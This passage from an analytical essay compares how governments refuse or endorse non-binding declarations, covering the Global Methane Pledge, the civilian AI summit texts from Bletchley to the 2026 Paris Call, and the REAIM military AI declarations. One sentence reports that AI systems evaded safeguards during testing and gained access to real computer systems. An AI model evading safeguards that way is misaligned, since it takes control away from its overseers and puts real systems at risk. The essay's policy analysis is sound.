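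The penalty was probably too small to change either government's mind. The two sums together were about 0.3% of the $1.7 billion in climate finance the U.S. government reported for that year. USAID's *Sustainable Forests and Coasts Work Plan* describes a project with Ecuador's environment ministry that was still running in 2012, so some cooperation continued. Both presidents criticized American influence, and giving in publicly over a few million dollars would have embarrassed them at home.

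Money seems to have had more effect on governments that were less committed to refusing. Inside Climate News' *More than a Quarter of World’s Poorest States ‘Associate’ with Copenhagen Accord* described fear of losing aid as one reason 14 of the 49 least developed countries had joined by then. The Maldives had been an outspoken critic of rich countries before Copenhagen but endorsed the Accord. In February 2010 its ambassador asked the United States for $50 million in projects and suggested that such help would show others the "advantages to be gained by compliance".

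Tying aid to endorsement also made a poor state's letter of support less informative about its climate policy, and a refusal more so.

### The Global Methane Pledge and the states outside it

Methane stays in the atmosphere for only about 12 years, so cutting emissions slows warming quickly. The United States and the European Union launched the Global Methane Pledge at the Glasgow climate conference in November 2021. Participants agree to take voluntary action towards a collective goal of cutting the world's methane emissions from human activity by at least 30% between 2020 and 2030. No country has a target of its own. About 100 governments joined at the start, and by 2026 the participants were 159 national governments and the European Commission. Ecuador, by then under a different government, is one of them.

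China, India, Russia, Iran, Algeria and South Africa have not joined the Global Methane Pledge. Any national government may join, so they count as refusers. *Global Methane Pledge* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) estimates that participants produced 61% of the world's methane emissions in 2024. If participants cut their emissions by 30% and everyone else's stayed level, the world total would fall by only about 18% (0.61 × 30%). To reduce the world total by 30% on their own, participants would have to cut their emissions by nearly half.

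The signatories are nowhere near that target. Hoppe and Scheewel compared ten large emitters inside the pledge with ten outside it. They found that emissions had risen between 2020 and 2024 in most of both groups, and found no evidence that signatories were doing better. The comparison uses raw trends and does not adjust for economic growth or selection effects. The pandemic also depressed oil and gas production in 2020, so starting from that year makes both groups look worse.

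Satellite data on methane from fossil fuels show a similar pattern. *The Global Methane Pledge at Mid-Point*, a study by Kayrros, which sells such data, covered major oil, gas and coal basins in nine countries. In 2024, emissions in the six signatories were 8.5% above their 2020 level, and the three non-signatories were doing no better.

Forecasts are slightly more favourable to the pledge. A UN assessment of November 2025 projected that methane emissions would rise 5% between 2020 and 2030 under current policies, down from the 9% forecast in 2021. Emissions would fall 8% if countries carried out all their plans (Insurance Journal's *World Is Off Course on Pledge to Slash Heat-Trapping Methane* (2025)). Economic changes contributed to the improved forecast, and the pledge may have too.

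Some participants have also passed serious rules, including Colombia, the European Union and Nigeria, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*. Nigeria had set a target for oil and gas methane before the pledge began, though Hoppe and Scheewel think that joining sped up its regulations. Most signatories have yet to take concrete action, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*, and their national climate plans together imply that their methane emissions will rise by about 15% between 2020 and 2030.

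### Australia joins without changing course

Australia's conservative coalition government refused to join the Global Methane Pledge in 2021. The National Party, its junior partner, has a rural base and opposed a methane target that might burden cattle farmers. Labor won the election of May 2022, and Australia joined the pledge that October.

The new government called the pledge "aspirational" and "non-binding", and said it would not introduce legislation, taxes or levies to reduce emissions from livestock. Agriculture produces half of Australia's methane. The government projects that total methane emissions will fall by only 1.5% between 2020 and 2030. Australia has several programmes for particular industries, but Hoppe and Scheewel found that joining the pledge had not led to a national methane target or a comprehensive strategy.

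Using satellite data, Kayrros found that methane emissions from Australia's Bowen Basin, a large coal-mining region, were well below their 2020 level in 2024. The decline occurred between 2019 and 2022, mostly before Australia joined the Global Methane Pledge, and did not continue in 2023 or 2024. Kayrros attributes it mainly to the closure of old mines. A study by Kayrros and the research group Ember also found that coal mines in eastern Australia emitted at least 40% more methane than officially estimated.

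Australia therefore converged formally but very little in substance. The election explains the timing, and the absence of national targets made it easy for the new government to join while protecting farmers. The endorsement was not a sign of falling emissions.

### China acts outside the pledge

China has taken more substantive steps without joining. At Glasgow it promised, in a joint declaration with the United States, to write its own methane plan. The plan, published in November 2023, set 2025 targets for coal-mine gas, animal manure and urban waste. The environment ministry has since tightened the standard for coal mines. Mines previously had to use drained gas if it was at least 30% methane, and the threshold is now 8% for mines that extract more than 10 cubic metres a minute. The IEA notes that China's latest national climate plan, which aims to cut all greenhouse gases to 7–10% below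 their peak by 2035, also lists better use of coal-mine gas as a measure.

The evidence on emissions is encouraging, but the improvement is hard to credit to the 2023 plan. *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers eastern and central China, which produce about 93% of the country's methane emissions. It estimates that emissions there grew by about 0.3 million tonnes a year, or roughly 0.6%, between 2019 and 2024. Earlier satellite studies had put growth in the 2010s at 0.4 to 1.1 million tonnes a year. Coal production rose by 4.1% a year, but methane from coal mines rose by only 0.8%.

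Much of this happened before the plan existed. Since 2019, a reformed Chinese subsidy had rewarded mines for capturing more gas. Production was also moving to surface mines, which release less methane. Their share of output rose from 17% in 2019 to 25% in 2023. These changes would probably have slowed emissions growth even if Beijing had not published a methane plan.

#### Is China's plan weaker or harder to check?

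One objection to the claim that China has converged is that a government writing its own plan will choose easy targets, and the evidence partly supports this. The plan aimed for mines to use 6 billion cubic metres of gas a year by 2025, but they were already using 5.7 billion in 2020. It also sets no limit on China's total methane emissions. The 2035 climate target covers all greenhouse gases together, and China did not specify the peak level from which it will measure the cut.

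| | Global Methane Pledge | China's 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Target for total emissions | 30% below 2020 by 2030, for the whole world | None |
| Targets for one country | None | Coal-mine gas, manure and urban waste, by 2025 |
| What outsiders can check | The world total, but no country's share of the task | Official figures on gas use and waste treatment |

The pledge is much more ambitious, but China's plan sets a target for a particular government. The Chinese government misses that target if mines use less gas than the plan requires, whereas nobody can say that Australia has broken the pledge if its emissions fall by only 1.5%.

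Researchers can use satellites to estimate a country's emissions whether or not it has joined, though not very precisely. Huang and colleagues found that emissions grew slowly in eastern and central China, while another team estimated that they fell there. China had fewer than ten ground stations measuring methane in 2025, so researchers have little local data to settle the disagreement.

Satellite estimates also give no reason to place more trust in the emissions reports of countries that joined the methane pledge. The Salata Institute's *Worldwide inference of national methane emissions by inversion of satellite observations* (2025) compares estimates for 2023 with countries' latest reports to the UN. China, which has not joined, reported 21.2 million tonnes of methane from coal, while the satellite estimate was 14.0 million. The United States, which co-founded the pledge, reported about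 8.5 million tonnes from oil and gas, while the satellite estimate was 13.2 million.

On balance, the reply is right that China's plan is weaker than the pledge's headline goal. Its argument about verification is less persuasive, because outsiders have trouble verifying either the plan or the pledge, and no signatory has promised a specific national cut.

### India and Russia

India has argued that much of its methane comes from the cattle and rice fields of small farmers, and that cutting it would threaten their livelihoods. The government has started to support capturing methane and converting waste into energy, which Kayrros calls early but promising. It is too early to say that India's policy is converging in substance with that of the signatories. The Salata Institute estimates that India's emissions from waste are more than twice what the country reported.

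The IEA estimates that Russia's oil and gas industry released just under 10 million tonnes of methane in 2025, and its coal mines nearly 4 million. Russia fines companies for methane emissions, but the fines are low and have exemptions. It does not reject every non-binding text on the subject, since it takes part in a separate voluntary initiative to end routine gas flaring by 2030.

Russia is also particularly difficult to monitor because ice, snow and long periods of winter darkness limit what satellites can observe. The Salata Institute's estimate for Russian oil and gas roughly matches the official report, but other satellite studies have produced higher figures. Outsiders might take years to find out whether Russia was quietly following the pledge or ignoring it.

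### The United States since 2025

The Trump administration has reversed much of the country's methane policy without formally leaving the pledge. It has delayed until January 2027 the deadlines for oil and gas companies to comply with federal rules, and Congress has delayed a planned fee on methane emissions until 2034. The administration has pressed the European Union to relax its own methane rules. It has also stopped reporting emissions to the UN, and President Trump's withdrawal order of January 2026 included the UN climate convention.

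McKenna (2025) reported in November 2025 that the United States was still in the pledge, and *Quantifying national, state, and oil/gas field methane emissions and trends* (Estrada, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) still counted it as a participant in July 2026. The administration could openly reject the pledge with a letter, but it may have seen no need to, since remaining on the list has not prevented it from doing anything.

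It is too early to see the effect of these reversals in emissions. Estrada and colleagues found that total US methane emissions were flat between 2019 and 2024 because oil and gas emissions fell by about 1.1% a year, offsetting a rise from livestock. Kayrros found an 18% increase since 2020 in three large oil and gas basins, so the trend depends partly on which areas and years researchers choose. Both studies end before Trump returned to office.

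Even after the reversals, American policy compares well with China's by some measures. The IEA projects that existing policies will reduce methane from fossil fuels by almost 20% in North America by 2030, compared with 10% in China. State governments have kept many of their own rules, and the federal government has so far delayed its deadlines rather than abolishing them. Still, a forecaster relying only on the 2021 list of signatories would have wrongly expected Washington to be tightening its rules in 2026 and Beijing to be doing little.

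### New governments and cheap compliance

Australia's case supports the claim that states that refuse to sign a declaration join it after their government changes, as the United States did with the two internet Calls. China, India and Russia provide no evidence either way, because the same leaders have been in power since the pledge began.

There is less support for the claim that states that refuse to sign fall in line with signatories once compliance becomes cheap. The IEA estimates that companies worldwide could avoid about 30% of methane emissions from fossil fuels at no net cost, because they could sell or use the gas they captured. For oil and gas in Russia and its neighbours, the share is about 40%. Yet Russia has neither joined the Global Methane Pledge nor introduced strong rules on methane.

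China's experience also fits the claim poorly. More than 90% of the possible methane reductions in its oil and gas industry would have no net cost, compared with about 30% in coal. Yet China has acted most clearly on coal, where the government already had reasons to control methane, including mine safety and gas supply. Low costs probably help, but a government or company still has to want the reductions enough to pay for the equipment first.

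Australia joined the Global Methane Pledge while planning almost no reduction in its emissions, and China could have done the same. The cost of cutting emissions alone therefore does not easily explain China's refusal. China may have been unwilling to follow an American and European initiative, or it may have expected critics to hold it to the 30% target even though the pledge assigned it no share. If the second explanation is right, China's refusal was more candid than Australia's endorsement, but China's public conduct is consistent with both explanations.

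## The record of the AI summits

China did not join the methane pledge, but in February 2025 it signed a statement on AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. A year later, all three endorsed the declaration of the next AI summit, in New Delhi. Whether the United States and Britain had changed their positions depends on how similar the two texts were.

### Seven texts in three years

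Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. Two more declarations came from outside the series. The leaders of Finland and Norway issued one in September 2026, as the UN General Assembly met, and President Macron issued the other in Paris that November. Military AI has a separate series of summits.

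| Text | States listed | Notable states not listed | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28, including the US, UK and China | None that attended | Work together to understand the risks of the most advanced AI |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10, including the US and UK | China | Cooperate on safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27, including the US and UK | China, Brazil, Ireland | Agree thresholds for unacceptable risk |
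| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58, including China and India | US, UK | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87, including the US, UK, China and Russia | South Africa, Nigeria | Widen access to AI through voluntary schemes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20, including Germany and Canada | US, China, UK, France, India, Japan | Test models before release and explore a new international institution |
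| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November 2026 | 9, including France, the UK and Japan | US, China, Germany, India | Share evaluations and warnings of serious incidents |

The European Union joined the first five texts, and the president of the European Commission signed the September Call.

Only some of the states missing from a summit text refused to sign it. Britain said publicly that it had decided against the Paris statement. China took part in the ministers' session in Seoul and did not sign, but it was not in the smaller leaders' session. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the text from the leaders' session, names only ten states and the EU. The ministers' text, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), omits Brazil and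 Ireland, which had both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and their absence drew little comment.

The lists of endorsers also change after the summits end. India first announced 88 endorsements of the New Delhi Declaration, which its IT minister broke down as 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The copy on the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 states, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund.

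The November Paris Call shows that an early list of a declaration's supporters can be incomplete. On the day of the meeting, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states and noted that the list was still open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) named nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anyone relying on the first list would have counted Britain among the states that stayed out.

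The least demanding texts have the most signatories. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported that ministers in Seoul promised to identify the level at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. The September and November 2026 texts also include specific requests about testing and incident reports, and each had far fewer endorsers than the Paris or New Delhi statements. The format explains part of the gap, because a summit with a hundred delegations has more potential signers than a video meeting of about 50 people.

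### The statement that Britain and the United States refused

According to TVC News, governments and AI companies had expected the Paris summit to set the "red lines" promised in Seoul. The summit instead produced the much broader Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories. The statement's six priorities include ensuring that AI is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy" and "avoiding market concentration". Others concern the digital divide, jobs, the environment and international cooperation.

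The text sets no risk thresholds and requires no tests or reporting. It commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments that companies made there. Its concrete parts are projects that some participants had already started, such as a public-interest AI platform and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Almost any government could have signed without changing a policy, so the burden of complying is an unlikely reason for refusing.

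Lack of time is also an unlikely reason for Britain and the United States not to have signed. The Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU members began a written vote on the statement on 5 February and had all approved it by the next evening. The leaders did not meet until 10 February. The Élysée also said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories, four more than the Canadian list, but neither Britain nor the United States had joined.

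### Two refusals with different reasons

A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Taken at face value, these objections mean Britain wanted a stronger text. According to Reuters, the government also said it would only sign up to initiatives in the national interest.

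The United States published no comparable explanation, so its objections must be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's remarks at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, opposed ideological bias in AI systems and cautioned other governments against working with authoritarian regimes, evidently meaning China.

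The complaint about regulation fits the EU's AI Act better than the Paris statement, which never mentions regulation. Other parts of the text were more awkward for Washington, as was China's signature. In its first three weeks, the Trump administration had ended federal diversity programmes and begun leaving the Paris climate agreement, and the statement's title contains the words "inclusive" and "sustainable". The text also promotes gender equality, gives the UN a role in AI governance, and expresses concern about market concentration, which applies mainly to American companies.

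So the statement apparently had too little governance for one refuser and too much for the other.

Britain's explanation is more believable because some independent critics made much the same complaint. Anthropic, an American AI company, called the summit a "missed opportunity", and some campaigners for AI safety urged governments not to sign. One of the best-known, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Deccan Herald that ambiguous pledges were "a step backwards". He wanted the summit to respond to the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Britain had commissioned, and to make the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul mandatory. A government that shared these concerns had a respectable reason to refuse.

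But Britain did not act much like such a government. It offered no alternative text and named no clause that it wanted to change. A note to the statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), limits it to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". Britain had accepted that limit twice. The note weakens the security objection but does not remove it, since criminals and terrorists can misuse civilian AI. Labour had also promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but a year after Paris it had not introduced a bill.

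Britain may instead have been following the United States. Alex Norris, a British minister, denied this on television, eWeek reported. His denial is weak evidence either way, but the circumstances were suggestive. Starmer was to visit President Trump at the White House later that month, hoping to avoid tariffs and discuss a technology deal, and an unnamed Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to be "downstream" of Washington.

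Three days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This is consistent with a sincere concern for security, but it would also have pleased Vance. Britain probably had both motives, and nothing it did in the following weeks distinguishes between them.

### What refusing cost Britain

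Britain's refusal drew immediate criticism at home. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, warned that refusing to sign risked undercutting the country's hard-won credibility as a leader in trustworthy AI. But UKAI, a trade association for British AI companies, cautiously welcomed the decision as a chance to work more closely with the United States. The criticism soon faded and never became a campaign like the one over the Safe Schools Declaration.

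Full Fact's warning was about reputation, and other governments' conduct gives some idea of whether it came true. A good test is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which government bodies compare methods for testing models. Eight of its ten members had signed the Paris statement. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, and Britain's institute became its coordinator. The Paris Call of November 2026 names this network as a way to make test results more comparable. France was therefore relying on a body that Britain coordinated, 21 months after Britain had refused to sign France's declaration.

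Britain's bilateral partnerships also continued, including with three countries that had signed in Paris. In August 2026 it signed an agreement on AI with Ukraine (Prime Minister's Office, *Joint Declaration of Intent*, 2026). In October it renewed a security partnership with Canada that covers sharing information on advanced models and possibly joint evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). In November it agreed to explore similar work with Norway (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

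Canada and Norway, with which Britain made these agreements, had also signed the September Call, which Norway co-led and Britain did not sign. When Britain announced its partnership with Canada, it even cited Canada's signature on the Call as a recent contribution to AI security. None of the three governments seems to have treated a signature as a condition for working together.

These agreements came long after February 2025, and Britain had since changed prime minister, so any early coolness might have passed. There is less evidence from 2025, but it supports the same conclusion. Britain and Canada also signed a partnership on growth and innovation that year.

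Britain lost little by being excluded from the statement's follow-up. Only a small minority of the signatories were founders of the public-interest platform, so most of them were outside it too. Britain and the United States both belong to the International Energy Agency, which was to run the energy observatory. There was no visible retaliation, and France invited Britain to join its next AI declaration.

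If Britain refused to sign partly to please Washington, the reward was unreliable. The two countries signed a technology agreement in September 2025, but the United States suspended it three months later over unrelated trade disputes. In September 2026 Britain said it was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, but gave no details (Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*).

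Britain's standing as a convener is harder to judge. It plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, when it will seek a "Manchester Compact". But the presidency rotates among the members, so holding it does not show that others still regard Britain as a leader on AI. The institute's position in the testing network is better evidence, because other governments had a choice about it. That position rests on expertise that Britain had funded since 2023 and that a refusal to sign could not remove.

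### Paris and New Delhi, clause by clause

The United States and Britain endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, the successor to the Paris statement, in February 2026, so both states count as cases of formal convergence. However, the two texts have little in common on the disputed points.

| Subject | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Wants AI to be safe and commends the summits at Bletchley and Seoul | Never uses the word; recognises the importance of "security in AI systems" |
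| Who should act on risks | Notes companies' voluntary commitments and promises further work on information integrity and transparency | Recognises "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that "enable innovation" |
| International governance | Supports a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel | Never mentions governance or the UN; promises cooperation "while respecting national sovereignty" |
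| Rights | Names human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection | Mentions none of them; refers to "social empowerment" |
| Market power | Wants to avoid concentration | Wants AI resources to be more affordable |
| Environment | Wants AI to be sustainable for the planet and welcomes an energy observatory | Wants AI systems to be energy-efficient, under voluntary principles |
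| Work | Creates a network to study the effects on jobs, and mentions working conditions | Encourages training, under voluntary principles |

The word "voluntary" appears once in the Paris statement and ten times in the much less demanding New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi declaration mostly "recognises" schemes or "takes note" of them, as the Copenhagen climate conference took note of its accord. States that endorsed the declaration did not promise to join the schemes.

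The New Delhi declaration left out nearly everything in the Paris text that could have bothered the Trump administration, but American policy had not softened. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Earlier that month, the United States had declined to back the second International AI Safety Report. Seven months after the summit, according to Stan, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected any global scheme to control the technology.

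India may have preferred the declaration's weaker wording for its own reasons, whether or not it also hoped to win over Washington. It has often resisted international limits on its own technology policy, and it wanted a summit about development and access. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the EU circulated nine days before the declaration, is almost identical to the final text, so if American negotiators extracted concessions, they did so before then.

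Britain's signature is harder to explain, because the New Delhi Declaration was worse than the Paris text by the standard Britain had set. In Paris, Britain had objected that the text was unclear about global governance and had too little on national security. The New Delhi Declaration does not address global governance, and on national security it has only a vague sentence about the security of AI systems.

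Expectations were higher in Paris, where governments were supposed to build on Seoul, and Britain may have refused to sign in protest at the missed chance. It may also have accepted the second text because it wanted good relations with India, with which it had recently concluded a trade agreement. A simpler explanation for both decisions is that Britain followed the United States, which had refused the first text and accepted the second. The two countries made the same choice on all six texts from Bletchley to the September Call. Four of those matches are weak evidence, because nearly all of America's allies endorsed the same texts, but in Paris Britain chose differently from almost all its other close partners.

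An endorsement in New Delhi also did not distinguish states that intended to restrain AI from those that did not. The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel all appear on the Indian embassy's list. It includes 51 of the 58 states that signed in Paris, but not Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay or the Vatican. These seven are unlikely to have turned against voluntary schemes for sharing AI. South Africa signed the far more demanding September Call seven months later.

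### The tougher texts of late 2026

The United States has joined neither of the two later declarations. The first, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), appeared on 21 September after several AI systems had evaded safeguards during testing and gained access to real computer systems. It calls for mandatory tests with independent evaluators before a model's release and for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and convene states when AI passes certain thresholds.

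Trump rejected global control of AI the next day, which explains the American absence. The absence of Britain, France and Japan is harder to explain, because the Finnish president's office does not list the governments it approached and the Call remains open to other leaders. All three countries signed the November text, which praises the September Call as part of the groundwork for cooperation, so they clearly did not object to every idea in the Call.

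The proposed institution may have been the difference. The November text addresses many of the same issues, including loss of control over AI, but goes no further than "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A government that wanted common tests without a new international body could accept the November text but not the earlier one. Britain also may not have wanted to endorse a competing approach the day before announcing its own plan for global principles through the G20.

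Britain signed the November Paris Call and the United States did not, the first time they had differed on any of the seven texts. The call emphasises cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and independent evaluation, which is close to what Britain had said was missing in 2025. This makes Britain's earlier explanation look somewhat more sincere. But Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and public concern about advanced AI had grown, so Britain's signature may reflect a change of government or circumstances more than a long-held position.

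The evidence that the United States refused to sign is stronger for November than for September. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, so Washington knew about the text and very probably could have joined. Taking part without signing let the United States hear others' plans and share its own views. Its participation suggests some interest in the subject, but not a willingness to accept common standards.

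The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did sign the Call, though Google and Meta did not. Signatory companies promised to disclose their models' known risks and to keep the ability to shut models down, including during training. As with the Christchurch Call on terrorist content, they can keep these promises without their government. But they also committed to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For these three companies the most important authority is American, and France and its partners can't supply that oversight.

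CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call was too weak. The Call still asks for more than the New Delhi Declaration does, and far fewer states endorsed it. Together, the American decisions in February and November show that the United States will join a statement on AI that creates no expectation of outside scrutiny, but has so far stayed out of those that do.

### Rival groupings

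China and the United States have each promoted their own scheme. President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It proposes that AI should always remain under human control, that governments should test and assess systems according to their risk, and that states should discuss a new international institution through the UN. It also opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI development, a clear reference to American controls on exports of advanced chips. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai.

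China had its own scheme but also endorsed the Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi texts, and in Paris its vice premier offered to share the country's achievements in AI. In 2024 China and the United States co-sponsored each other's UN resolutions on AI, and the General Assembly adopted both without a vote. On space weapons, by contrast, each government voted against the other's texts.

China's absence from the September Call is unlikely to reflect a dislike of its principles, because Xi's initiative also included human control, testing and an international institution. China may not have been invited, or may have been unwilling to follow a European-led group with a different idea of who should run the institution. It had turned down the Seoul ministers' statement in 2024, when the United States and its allies dominated the list of signatories. Both cases fit an objection to the forum better than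 an objection to restraint, although agreeing on principles is much easier than letting foreign evaluators test one's models.

The United States launched Pax Silica in Washington in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign. The Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, attended the launch but did not sign.

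Pax Silica shows that the Trump administration did not object to non-binding declarations in general, and that its refusal to sign in Paris was not a retreat from all cooperation with other states on AI. The administration wanted declarations that strengthened American industry and allies against China, and avoided those that might give outsiders a say over American companies.

Exclusion from Pax Silica, an American-led group intended to reduce dependence on China, could also do more harm than exclusion from a summit statement, because its members make or control many of the chips and machines that other countries need. India was not among the first signatories, and opposition politicians criticised the government for being left out. India joined on 20 February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. In the same week, it gathered endorsements from the United States and China for a declaration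 about sharing AI with everyone.

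## The record on military AI declarations

The AI summits' declarations leave out military uses, which governments discuss at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands and South Korea started this series in 2023, and it has produced three non-binding texts. China and the United States both endorsed the first, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. Researchers can therefore check an explanation for one refusal against what the same state did with the next text.

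### From recognising risks to keeping audit trails

The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) produced in The Hague makes few demands on states. In ten of its 25 paragraphs, the endorsers only "recognise", "note" or "see a need" for something, and the firmest request is for states to develop national frameworks and principles for military AI. It also acknowledges that a state that adopts AI too slowly may suffer a military disadvantage. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counted 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), put the number above 60.

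The REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a Blueprint for Action, which added a clause on nuclear weapons and a commitment to discuss testing and oversight (REAIM, 2024). South Korea's foreign ministry counted 61 endorsers, according to *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). About 30 other governments, including China's, sent representatives but did not endorse it, Lee reported for Reuters in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*.

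Spain hosted the third summit in February 2026, in A Coruña, and wanted "concrete, practical, and realistic steps", according to its Foreign Ministry's *Summit 2026*. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) lists tasks that a defence ministry would have to assign to someone.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | About 60 | 61 | 35 on the day, later 45 |
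| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Testing | Warns against adopting AI without enough of it | Commits states to discuss protocols | Wants requirements in doctrine and procurement, and each system tied to the uses it was tested for |
| Accountability | Humans remain responsible | Responsibility can never pass to machines | Audit trails, incident reports and clear chains of command |
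| Openness between states | Exchange good practices | Exchange information and consult | Share policies and legal-review methods where security allows; consider visits and crisis communications |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over their use | Not mentioned |

Even the A Coruña text is undemanding by arms control standards. Endorsing states are expected to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a responsible official, and no institution checks whether they do. The main consequence of endorsing the text would be that critics could quote it against the state.

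As the texts became more specific, the number of endorsers held at about 60 in Seoul, although China left, and fell only in A Coruña. In 2024 Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Lee that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off. After the third summit, his colleague Yasmin Afina, who had advised on it, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn.

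But much else had changed between the second summit and the third. The United States had a new president, and the meeting had slipped from September 2025 to February 2026. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, mentions the dispute over Greenland. Three texts are too few to show how much of the drop came from the wording and how much from the politics.

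### Late endorsements in A Coruña

Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 states at the summit had endorsed the text on its final day. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and an undated list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. REAIM therefore had 26 fewer endorsers than in Seoul by the first count and 16 fewer by the last. If all the late joiners had attended, the share of participants endorsing rose from 41% to 53%, still below the 60% to 67% in Seoul.

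At least ten of the states that reporters counted as non-signatories on the day had therefore not firmly refused. Some were probably waiting for clearance at home. Others may have waited to see whether the United States would object to its allies signing, which would also explain a delay of a few weeks. The United States and China had the same extra time and still did not sign.

Most American allies did not follow the United States. The list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. Britain is also on it, although it made the same choice as the United States on every civilian AI declaration until November 2026. Its inclusion weakens the case that Britain simply copies American decisions on AI texts, at least on military ones.

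Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are not on the list of signatories. All five had co-sponsored a UN resolution on military AI two months earlier, so they are unlikely to object to the subject itself. They lie on or near NATO's eastern edge and depend heavily on American protection. They might have stayed out to avoid irritating Washington, to keep their options open in a war with Russia, or because they had not finished the paperwork. The list doesn't show which reason applies, and some of the five may not have sent delegations.

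### China and the nuclear clause

The Seoul Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". China's refusal to endorse a text containing this clause worried some observers. GZERO Media titled its 2024 piece *China's nuclear noncommitment*, framing the refusal as specifically about nuclear weapons.

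China did not give this as its reason. Asked about the summit the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China had attended by invitation, had explained its principles, including prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and would "remain open and constructive" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). She did not mention the Blueprint. In *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), the state-run newspaper Global Times accused foreign media of having "hyped" the refusal but offered no other explanation for it.

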